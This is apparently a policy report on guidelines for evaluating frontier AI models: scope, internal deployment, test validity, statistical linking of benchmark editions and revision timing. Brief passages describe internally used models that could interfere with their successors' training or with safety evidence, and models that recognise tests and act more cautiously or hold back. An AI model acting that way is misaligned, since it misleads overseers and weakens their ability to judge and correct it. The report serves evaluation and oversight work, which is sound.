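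These results are not a reliable guide to how the models of late 2026 would perform. Hong and colleagues note that developers have since built specialised biology systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which the general models got wrong. Users may also have become better at working with AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Software that guides users through each step might also help them get more out of the same model.

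The trial's estimate therefore applies only to those models as used by those participants, who were novices working alone. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. The trial also did not test whether AI could help a well-funded team of specialists design a new weapon. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for that danger, and guidelines would need a separate test for it.

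### Only before release, or inside the company too?

Outside evaluators have usually tested nearly finished models shortly before public release. This timing suits harms that depend on outsiders having access, since an attacker can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals or leaks it. It also gives evaluators the same fixed version to test. Inside a developer, versions and permissions change constantly, so a finding about one version or set of permissions may not hold for the next.

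However, companies use their models internally long before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities and was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers and studies loss of control, lists on its *Global Policy* page an April 2025 report that called the governance of internal use a "critical blind spot".

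Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose long before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluations itself. But UK AISI, a government body that does not compete for contracts, also sees risks emerging during development.

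Internal use matters most for loss of control. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as capability, covering systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The company expects systems used inside AI developers to meet these conditions first, because they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. An evaluator who sees only the model can measure its capacity for subterfuge but can't find out what the developer has connected it to.

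Brundage and colleagues describe a related error they call portfolio blindness. An auditor may correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. Auditors would routinely make this error if the guidelines covered only models awaiting release.

Legal requirements also now extend beyond release. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's and New York's laws and the EU code all require plans for managing the risks of internal use. Britain has no such law, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. Guidelines that began at release would give developers little help in deciding what these plans should contain.

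The case for covering internal use is stronger than the case for leaving it out. The AI Security Institute's incident affected real people even though it involved a test and not a public product. The timing of tests can differ by domain. Tests for manipulation by outside users can wait until the product is nearly finished, because its protections affect the result. Tests for loss of control and automated research should begin when a company first lets a new model act as an agent on its own systems. Cyber tests should be run at both points.

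Internal testing would extend the guidelines to things that no benchmark can measure, such as whether monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to an alarm. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators working inside the company start with agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment.

### Catastrophic risks only, or everyday harms as well?

All five domains concern rare and very severe events. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that this focus is too narrow. The paper is about licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria, but its argument applies equally to the guidelines those bodies would use. It notes that one draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk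 of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most of the harm that AI does today, such as a faulty hiring tool turning away thousands of qualified people, falls far below that threshold.

Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to examine the finished system where people use it. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use might justify an outside evaluation. Organisations that buy AI need evidence about such uses, and in a survey the paper cites, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Kalkar and colleagues fear that if developers' concerns shape the whole field, evaluators will become very good at answering developers' questions but remain poor at answering other people's.

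The main objection to a wider scope is that it would spread scarce expertise too thin. Much of the evidence for this comes from Kalkar and colleagues, who describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely tied to the leading companies. The work they propose would also need interviewers, specialists in each sector, and sometimes people with local knowledge or experience of disability. A maintainer that tried to cover hiring, medicine, schools and biological weapons in one document might cover none of them well. Anthropic also cites focus as its reason for limiting its safety policy to catastrophic risks, although it says it addresses other harms elsewhere.

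This objection is only partly right. A specialist in hiring discrimination would not have tested a model's virology knowledge, so bringing one in takes nobody away from biosecurity. Kalkar and colleagues also see the current evaluators' similar backgrounds as a weakness, because people who share a view of AI risk may overlook the same things. Risk areas do compete for people who understand test design and statistics, for money, and for the maintainer's attention.

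A better reason for restraint is that everyday harms depend on the setting. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one setting should not be assumed to hold in another, since the users, data and procedures differ. If so, guidelines for frontier models can't specify one test for both a benefits office and a hospital. Each sector needs its own guidance, written by people who know it. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) draws a similar boundary by covering providers of the most capable models but not AI systems built on them.

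Some common harms do cross that boundary. Emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm can arise from the way a model converses, and the same model may hold millions of conversations in different products. An evaluator can test for this once, at the developer, and everyone who builds on the model can use the result. Guidelines could reasonably keep the severe risks as their core and add an everyday harm when it comes largely from the model itself and recurs across many uses. They would not cover discrimination by a particular hiring tool, but could cover a tendency of the underlying model to rate equally qualified people differently.

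### How to add a domain

Any fixed list of capabilities and risks will eventually miss something, so the guidelines need a procedure for adding to it. None of the main documents describes such a procedure for a jointly written text, but they contain most of its parts.

Anyone should be able to propose a domain, because developers may be the first to notice a new ability, while doctors, teachers or security teams may be the first to see the damage. A panel from several sectors should decide which proposals to accept. According to METR's comparison, an internal advisory group at OpenAI approves the company's threat models, so the company chooses the dangers on which others will judge it. Evaluators would have a different conflict of interest if they made the choice, since each new domain could bring them more work. Kalkar and colleagues would not let evaluators decide which risks warrant intervention,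 and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The panel could therefore decide which risks to test without deciding how much of each is tolerable.

Evidence in proposals to the panel could follow the sequence in the EU code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers first list possible risks from broad types, including risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. They then write a scenario for each risk they identify, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out. A proposal should include such a scenario, stating who would use the model, what they would do with it and who would be harmed. It should also explain what AI adds to the danger beyond existing tools and give some sign that current or forthcoming models are close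 to making the scenario possible.

That sign can take different forms. The panel can ask for documented incidents of a frequent harm. For a possible catastrophe, it should accept weaker evidence, such as a high score on a bottleneck test, because waiting for an incident would defeat the purpose. A new kind of ability can also be enough. For example, the Frontier Model Forum recommends a thorough assessment when a model has a new mode of input or output that could help someone with laboratory work, even if its general scores are below the frontier. Other commercially valuable features, such as a longer memory for text, may need no new test.

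A good test will take time to build, and models will keep improving in the meantime. When the AI Security Institute tested leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, their cyber abilities matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If other domains follow a similar pattern, a maintainer that spends a year perfecting a test may finish after the ability has become freely available. A provisional test should therefore apply within weeks of the panel's decision.

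Evaluators could build a test from existing methods. They would compare the new model with its predecessor on the closest available benchmark, have specialists spend a fixed number of hours trying to produce the harm, and publish both results without a pass mark. The guidelines should allow a finding of "insufficient evidence", as Kalkar and colleagues recommend for evaluations generally, so that a developer cannot present a weak test as proof of safety.

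Emotional dependence could be an early case. A group of psychiatrists might propose it, citing incident records and a scenario in which a lonely user gradually withdraws from other people. For the provisional test, clinicians could play such a user in long conversations with the old and new models, and other clinicians could rate the transcripts without knowing which model produced them. The ratings would show whether the new model behaves worse than the old one, though not how many real users come to harm. This comparison is enough for a first warning while researchers prepare a study that follows real users over several months.

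## What must the guidelines specify so that results are valid and comparable between editions?

A provisional test for a new domain only has to show whether a new model behaves worse than its predecessor. An established test must support stronger conclusions, such as that a model has crossed a risk threshold or that models have improved since the last edition. Evaluators can draw such conclusions only if they settle eight points before running the test. The table shows these points for an invented test of whether a model can find security flaws in software.

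| Point to settle | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the model before adding safeguards against cyber misuse |
| Construct | The ability to find exploitable faults in unfamiliar programs without human help |
| Items | 100 programs with one known fault each, sampled from a written list of program types |
| Elicitation | One run with the same settings for every model, and one with the best settings for this model |
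| Scoring | A success if the model's attack triggers the fault; refusals counted separately |
| Baseline | The previous model, and security engineers with the same tools and time limit |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for programs of these types in general |
| Permitted conclusion | A sentence drafted in advance for each range of scores |

### From the decision to the score

The number an evaluator should report depends on the decision it will inform. The average success rate over single attempts is a poor guide to both the risk of misuse and the safety of unsupervised use. An attacker can run a model many times and needs only one working attack, so a test of misuse should measure the chance of at least one success in several attempts. A company that lets the same model change its software unsupervised needs it to succeed every time.

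NAAIMES also treats preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model, which makes it harder to pick a flattering metric after seeing the results.

The construct has to be narrow enough to test. "Cyber ability" includes finding a fault, exploiting it and avoiding detection, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to measure such components separately. Evaluators should also record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related to it, or predicts a real outcome.

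Statistics can help check the choice of benchmark. Models' scores should agree closely on benchmarks that measure the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely on benchmarks that measure different things (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to examine 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Discriminant validity is especially important in safety testing, because an "honesty" benchmark that ranks models exactly as a mathematics test does may be measuring only general ability.

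The items should sample the tasks that the construct describes, and each needs a correct answer key. Good items are harder to write than they look. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of questions that people find easy, which Google researchers wrote in groups of close variants. After removing the groups that proved too hard for people, the researchers audited the remaining 251 groups and rejected 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults.

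Human judgements of difficulty are also a poor guide to which questions are hard for models. GPQA-Diamond is a set of advanced science questions whose writers labelled them by difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its work on evaluation statistics, these labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for 22 frontier models. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, where models often failed. Evaluators therefore need to measure difficulty by testing the items on several models.

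Using the same elicitation settings for every model makes comparisons fair but can understate a model's best performance. The strictest score in Google's benchmark is the chance that a model answers a whole group of similar questions correctly on every attempt. At the highest reasoning effort tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At low effort, the older model lost 2.5 points, while the newer one lost at least 18 and fell behind. Guidelines that set effort to low would therefore rank these two models in the opposite order from guidelines that set it to the highest level tested.

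The guidelines should ask for results under both fixed settings, to compare models and editions, and the best settings, to judge risk. Evaluators can always try one more prompt in search of the best settings, so the guidelines also need to state a minimum effort for that run, such as a number of expert hours and a computing budget.

Both runs assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which may not hold if it recognises the test. A model that acts more cautiously under test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back will look less capable. If new models recognise tests more often than old ones did, harmful behaviour could also appear to decline between editions even if behaviour in use has not changed. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report cases where a model mentions that it is being tested and to discuss the possible effect on the result, but this misses models that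 notice a test without mentioning it.

Scoring rules can move a result by several percentage points. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because all their questions were harmless. Counting refusals as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strict measure from 63.0% to 67.4%. Evaluators should report refusals separately in tests of dangerous knowledge, where refusals can hide what a model knows.

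The choice of grader matters less if somebody checks its work. Kelly and colleagues used one of Google's models to grade the answers and an Anthropic model to review those marked wrong, and the reviewer flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. Replacing the grader between editions is riskier. Costa (2026) notes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress, that a different AI judge can give the same answers different scores. A maintainer who wants a better grader should first have the old and new ones mark the same stored answers and publish the difference.

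A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score, but it depends on who took the test and how. In Kelly and colleagues' study, four people tried the original question in each group, using only pen and paper. They answered 90.8% of the questions in the final benchmark correctly, which is below the best models' scores. That figure somewhat overstates human performance, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. On the full set of candidate questions, people scored 80.3%. The guidelines should require evaluators to report the participants' expertise, tools and time limit, along with any exclusions, so that readers can interpret claims of "human-level" performance.

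### What does 80 out of 100 mean?

Suppose the model in the example finds the fault in 80 of the 100 programs. The standard error measures how much such a score would typically vary from one sample of programs to another:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 72% to 88%.

This interval applies to programs of these types in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it. Evaluators often confuse the two. A company that wants to know how the model would do on its own software needs the generalized figure.

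Repeating the same test makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy more certain but may do little for the estimate of generalized accuracy. If the evaluator runs all 100 programs ten times and the average stays at 80%, then at one extreme the model finds the same 80 faults every time and never finds the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is then almost certainly 80%, but the standard error for generalized accuracy is still 4 points, because another sample of programs might have contained 15 or 25 hard ones.

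At the other extreme, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on every program. Each run then adds new information, and the standard error falls to √(0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Real tests lie in between. If half of the variance comes from differences between programs and half from chance, ten runs reduce the standard error from 4 points to about 3, and more runs could never bring it below 2.8. A single run on 400 programs would reduce it to 2 points with 400 attempts instead of 1,000.

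To find out where a test lies between these extremes, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model. It works with the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In its simplest form:

log-odds of success = the AI model's general level + an adjustment for the item

Each item's adjustment stays the same every time the AI model attempts that item, and the method treats the adjustments as random draws from a larger population of items. Repeated attempts at one item show how much results vary by chance, while differences between items show how varied the population is. Benchmark accuracy is the predicted chance of success averaged over the items in the test, and generalized accuracy is the average over the whole estimated population.

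Keller and colleagues tried this on three public benchmarks. They show that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on a leaderboard may be weak evidence of greater skill at that kind of task. They also found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Despite the equal scores, results varied more between questions on the tables and more between attempts at the same question on the arguments. An evaluator with money for more testing should probably spend it on new questions for the tables and more repetitions for the arguments.

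Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they need more assumptions, including that the items resemble a sample from the wider class. If a team picked its 100 programs because they were easy to set up, no formula can turn the score into an estimate for software in general.

### Right once, or right every time

Humanity's First Exam uses simple questions for the kind of repeated testing that Princeton researchers recommended for agents. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that keep the same logic but change details such as names, wording or layout. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question.

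The researchers used the six attempts to estimate three chances of success. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Its chance of being right on a single attempt is 5/6, or 83%. Its chance of being right at least once in four attempts is 100%, because any four of the six include a correct one. Its chance of being right all four times is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways of choosing four attempts avoid the mistake. For the strict score, the researchers calculated this last chance for each of the four questions in the group and multiplied the results together.

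The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. On the strict score, which requires all sixteen answers in a group to be right, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models grew on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The top models did much better, which means their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every attempt. Operators would struggle to identify such tasks in advance, because when one of the twelve best models made errors in a group, it usually made them on one question and solved the other three every time.

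The 86% does not measure how reliable models are on all easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, and more than half include a picture, where models make most of their mistakes. Joint guidelines could still include the method, with evaluators repeating each item, varying its wording and reporting the strict score beside the average. The method would also suit tests of safeguards, which have to hold every time an attacker tries to get past them.

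### What the evaluator may conclude

The NAAIMES document does not cover how to interpret results, so joint guidelines would have to. In the example, the score supports the claim that, with these tools and this budget, the model finds between 72% and 88% of known faults in programs of the listed types. It does not show that the model could break into a defended network, which requires further skills. If the model had found only ten faults, the evaluator could say that this amount of effort did not bring out the ability, but not that the model lacks it.

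The intended use also matters. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

The guidelines also need a rule for results near a threshold. If the threshold in the example were 85%, the score of 80% would be below it but the interval would include it. A cautious rule would compare the upper end of the interval, 88%, with the threshold. This would cause more false alarms, especially in small tests, but would give developers a reason to run larger ones.

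### When the questions change

When two models attempt the same items, the comparison between them is often more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose a second model finds 74 of the 100 faults, compared with the first model's 80. If the models were tested on different samples of programs, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points and would mean very little. If they were tested on the same programs, and the first model succeeded on eight where the second failed while the second succeeded on two where the first failed, the standard error would be about 3 points. The first model's lead would then be suggestive, though not conclusive.

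A new edition removes this advantage by replacing items that have leaked or become too easy, but raw scores from the two editions are then not comparable. *GIM* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, points out that 70% on easy questions does not indicate the same ability as 70% on hard ones.

Educational testing has long had a way to separate the two. The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the difference between them:

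P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2. If the first edition contains only the easier questions and the second only the harder ones, the model's expected score falls by 46 percentage points although the model has not changed. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies the formula behind these percentages to language models, estimating abilities and difficulties from records of which questions each model answered correctly.

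Scores from two editions are not comparable until evaluators link the editions, because each edition's scale has its own arbitrary zero. The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction the same.

### Linking two editions with shared questions

The usual link between editions is a set of anchor items, which are questions that appear in both. Suppose the first edition contains only questions of difficulty 0. The second keeps 20 of them and adds 60 harder ones. An evaluator who analyses the second edition separately, setting zero at its average difficulty, gets the figures in the right-hand column.

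| | On the first edition's scale | On the second edition's own scale |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the 20 shared questions | 0 | −1.5 |
| Difficulty of the 60 new questions | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ability of the AI model | 1 | −0.5 |

The shared questions have not changed, so the difference of 1.5 must come from the scales. Adding 1.5 to every figure in the right-hand column puts everything on the first edition's scale, and the model's ability is 1 again, even though its raw score fell from 73% to 38%. If the second scale is also stretched or compressed, evaluators need a multiplier as well as a shift. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) estimates both by matching expected scores on the anchors across periods.

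That method assumes that the anchors' average difficulty stays the same. Individual anchors may become a little easier or harder, as long as the changes cancel out. Contamination breaks this assumption because it makes every leaked question easier.

Suppose the 20 shared questions leak into the training data of all the models that evaluators use to calibrate the second edition. The models' real ability is still 1, but they now answer 95% of the shared questions correctly instead of 73%. Because the calibration treats those questions as unchanged, it estimates the models' ability at 2.9. They still answer only 27% of the new questions correctly, so it estimates the difficulty of those questions at 3.9 instead of 2. If a later model with a real ability of 1 had never seen the leaked questions and took only the new ones, it would also score 27% and get an estimated ability of 2.9, so the results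 would show progress across the whole field that had not happened.

Evaluators can drop anchors that have become easier than the rest, but this fails if all the anchors leaked together. The *GIM* paper compares scores on public and private questions to check for contamination, and a maintainer could do the same with anchors and new secret items. Evaluators can also rerun an old model whose training ended before the leak. Its success rates on the anchors and the new items show how much harder the new items are.

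Anchors also fail when models become too capable for them. On questions of difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 5 scores 99.3% and one with an ability of 6 scores 99.8%, a difference too small to detect with 20 questions. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to extend the scale. It fixes the difficulties of its anchors using nine reference models, with 40 attempts at each question. When a new model is outside the range of those nine, a search program generates questions that the new model gets right about half the time, and the reference models then attempt these too. This last step is probably the weak point, because reference models that almost never solve a question provide little information about how hard it is.

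No anchor can link editions that measure different things. If the second edition of the software test asked models to attack a whole network, its results would belong to a new series. Version labels can show when an edition has changed this much. NAAIMES suggests a scheme in which the first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions and adjustments, and the third for corrections. The guidelines could require a published link whenever the second number changes, and a new series or a strong justification whenever the first changes.

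### How well linking has worked for AI benchmarks

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), which added benchmarks to a collection one at a time while keeping the difficulties of earlier anchor questions fixed. With 100 anchors per benchmark, this method could predict a model's full score to within 2 to 3 percentage points. For MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, 100 questions are less than 1% of the total. Anchors that covered the whole range of difficulty worked much better than those that best separated strong models from weak ones.

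But the researchers had results from about 400 models, and they simulated the passage of time by adding existing public benchmarks in random order. On one of their two collections, predictions became reliable only with about 100 reference models. Few dangerous-capability tests will have results from so many, and a simulation leaves out the leaks and new kinds of model that will affect real editions. Costa also cites simulation evidence that such estimates can be unstable when the group of models is small or closely related.

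Evaluators can link tests through shared models instead of shared questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that AI models don't get tired or remember the questions, as people who take an exam twice may, so the same models can take every part of a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of overlap to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. It fits an S-shaped curve similar to Rasch's to 1,324 average scores. Because it uses averages, the method cannot identify an individual question that has leaked or has a wrong answer.

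Ho and colleagues' scale also reduces each model to a single number, which hides differences between its abilities. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. A single scale might do for tracking general progress, but safety guidelines should use a separate one for each domain, since a model could improve quickly at cyberattacks and slowly at biology. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them, a problem that will often affect links between benchmarks at the frontier.

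Costa tested how well published scores link one version of a benchmark to the next, using the seven AI models with results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. A model with twice the horizon of another on version 1.0 had about 2.3 times the horizon on version 1.1, so a trend line that simply joined the two versions would exaggerate progress. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in the slope of such a link would take 23 to 31 shared models if they were spread across the scale as these seven are. Choosing models to cover the whole range could reduce that number.

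Maintainers can't assume that old models will stay available. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions but could not include it in their final results, because Google had since withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to its successor. Costa recommends retesting a standing panel of open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. Since these lag behind the best closed models, developers would also need to keep a few retired frontier models available for calibration.

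Human trials are harder to link between editions because they have few tasks and take weeks. The most practical way to link them would be to have an extra group of participants in each new trial use a model from the previous trial. This adds a good deal to the cost, but without it a higher success rate could reflect better participants, easier tasks or more experience with AI rather than a better model.

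The guidelines should therefore set a minimum number of shared questions and models for each type of test, and require evaluators to publish the conversion between editions with its margin of error. They also need to specify what evaluators record, because the conversion cannot correct for unrecorded changes in prompts or computing budget. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), another attempt to put scores on a common scale, uses only scores with documented sources and settings.

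### Secret questions and outside checking

Anchor items most need to stay secret because they remain in use the longest. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that current benchmark scores reflect a mix of memorisation and real generalisation.

*Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023) proposed that independent "evaluation authorities" should hold test data and measure whole categories of AI product. The proposal was modelled on Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical safety since 1894. The authorities would keep the data private, update it as the world changes and control the release of scores.

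Access to scores also needs to be controlled, because scores reveal information about the hidden test. If a developer submits ten versions of a model, each with an independent 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best will score about 86% by luck. A developer that keeps choosing the highest scorer will also gradually fit its models to the test. Guidelines could limit the number of submissions or require evaluators to report every attempt.

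NIST now runs a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under its July road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute a task with a dataset that others cannot access, and model providers submit AI models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment, so the questions do not have to leave it. NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's scores and their uncertainty.

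AITE is still small. It began with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes for hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and users should not expect similar results on new data or tasks. None of the three tests for severe risks, but the arrangement would suit such tests well because a public set of questions about weapons could itself be dangerous.

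Keeping test questions and answers secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Kelly and colleagues rejected nearly half the groups of questions they audited, and someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether another test had a similar audit. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. Finding such errors requires access to the tasks and answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each question so that other researchers can check whether it works as intended.

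Kelly and colleagues published 28 of their 136 groups of questions and kept the other 108 private. Outsiders can judge the style and quality of the public questions, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones may have trained on them. However, Google holds the private questions and also ranks its own models on them. Its models did not come first, but a maintainer with no model in the ranking would be a better choice to hold the private questions.

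Joint guidelines could require most questions to be published when an edition expires, except in domains where they would help an attacker. Anchor questions, which link editions, would have to stay secret for as long as they serve that purpose, so the public would not see the questions on which every long-term comparison depends. A few outside reviewers should therefore inspect the anchors under a confidentiality agreement before each new edition. They would need the answer keys and question-by-question results, and the right to publish how many anchors they rejected and why.

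## How often should the guidelines be revised, and what should trigger a revision?

Each new edition requires its maintainer to do another round of anchor reviews and score conversions. But while an old edition stays in use, evaluators keep running tests that no longer suit the newest models. Most bodies that publish evaluation guidelines promise updates without giving a date, and have not said how they would weigh these problems against each other.

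### The record so far

NIST has published two drafts of AI 800-1, its guidelines on deliberate misuse, but apparently no final edition. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed the first by six months and was open for comment until 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024, updated March 2026) describes the draft as still active in August 2025, 13 months after the first version. Slow drafting may not be the only reason for the delay, since a new US administration took office in January 2025 and later gave the institute responsible a new mission.

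Later American drafts have not progressed much faster. NIST's benchmark guide, AI 800-2, was probably still a draft ten months after its release, and NIST can't finalize its guide on human uplift until the comment period ends in late February 2027.

The international network of government institutes was quicker, with an American draft to build on. It finished its document seven months after the San Diego meeting that NIST hosted, but UK AISI mentions no date for a revision in its account of the network's plans.

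Two government publishers make it easy to see how old a text is. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems numbered SP 2400-102e2026, where "e2026" gives the edition year. Earlier editions were dated 2023 and 2025. Japan AISI gives its evaluation guide software-style version numbers. Versions 1.00 and 1.10 cover the opening topics, from toxic output to high-risk use, in the same order, which suggests a modest revision.

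The EU's AI Act sets no timetable for reviewing the code of practice, although it mentions new standards in particular as a reason to do so. But companies that sign the code must reassess their own safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate, according to METR's comparison of safety frameworks. They must give each update a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The same rules could apply to joint guidelines.

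ISO, the international standards body, says a formal standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. Developers revise their own frameworks more often. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison promise updates, but METR quotes a review interval for only five. Microsoft planned to discuss changes every six months, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and G42 planned yearly reviews.

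### How far models move while an edition is in force

Suppose that some measured ability doubles every D months. The drafters take L months to write an edition, which then stays in force for T months. By the time its replacement arrives, the ability has grown since drafting began by a factor of

2^((L + T) / D).

METR's time-horizon series gives one estimate of D. The original 2025 paper found that the length of the software tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Version 1.1 of the series, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) measures how efficiently models choose AI research experiments. On its eight tasks, that efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

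The table assumes six months of drafting.

| Time in force | Ability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 64 times | about 1,450 times | about 16,400 times |
| 12 months | about 6 times | about 23 times | 64 times |
| 6 months | about 3 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Shortening the drafting by three months does as much good as replacing the edition three months sooner, because guidelines go out of date while they are being written as well as while they are in force. With a four-month doubling time, an edition that took six months to write is behind by a factor of 2.8 on the day it comes out. A draft that waits 13 months, as AI 800-1 did, is behind by a factor of about 9.5 before anyone has to use it.

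None of these figures measures growth in risk. A model that can work on a software task for eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, because an attacker may still lack materials, money or laboratory skill. But a small improvement can matter a great deal if it removes the last obstacle. The top row is a good reason to avoid a 36-month edition, although it is a weak forecast of what models will do by the end of one, since nobody can be confident that a doubling time will stay the same for three and a half years.

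### How long a test lasts

The maintainer needs to know how long a test will go on telling models apart, and that depends on how hard it is at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of ability also doubles a model's odds of success on the test. A model that scores 20% has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and one that scores 95% has odds of 19 to 1. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(19 / 0.25) ≈ 6.2 doublings,

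or about 25 months if ability doubles every four months. A test on which the best model already scores 50% would reach 95% in only 17 months. Slow drafting uses up some of this time. If the best model scores 20% when the drafters choose the questions, it will score about 41% when they publish six months later.

This estimate covers only saturation, but tests also fail in other ways. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, each checked by people, in August 2024, and it became one of the main measures of coding ability. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

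The benchmark had therefore lasted about 18 months. A three-year edition of the guidelines built on it would have relied for half its term on a test that the publisher had abandoned. An annual review might have caught the problem in time, but only if somebody had kept checking for leaks and faulty answers between reviews. OpenAI also had to decide for itself when to drop the benchmark, although it sells models that the benchmark ranked. A retirement rule in the guidelines would take that decision away from developers.

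A saturated test can still be useful. A maintainer could stop using a set of knowledge questions to compare models but keep it for screening, to identify which models need harder tests.

### Fixed calendars

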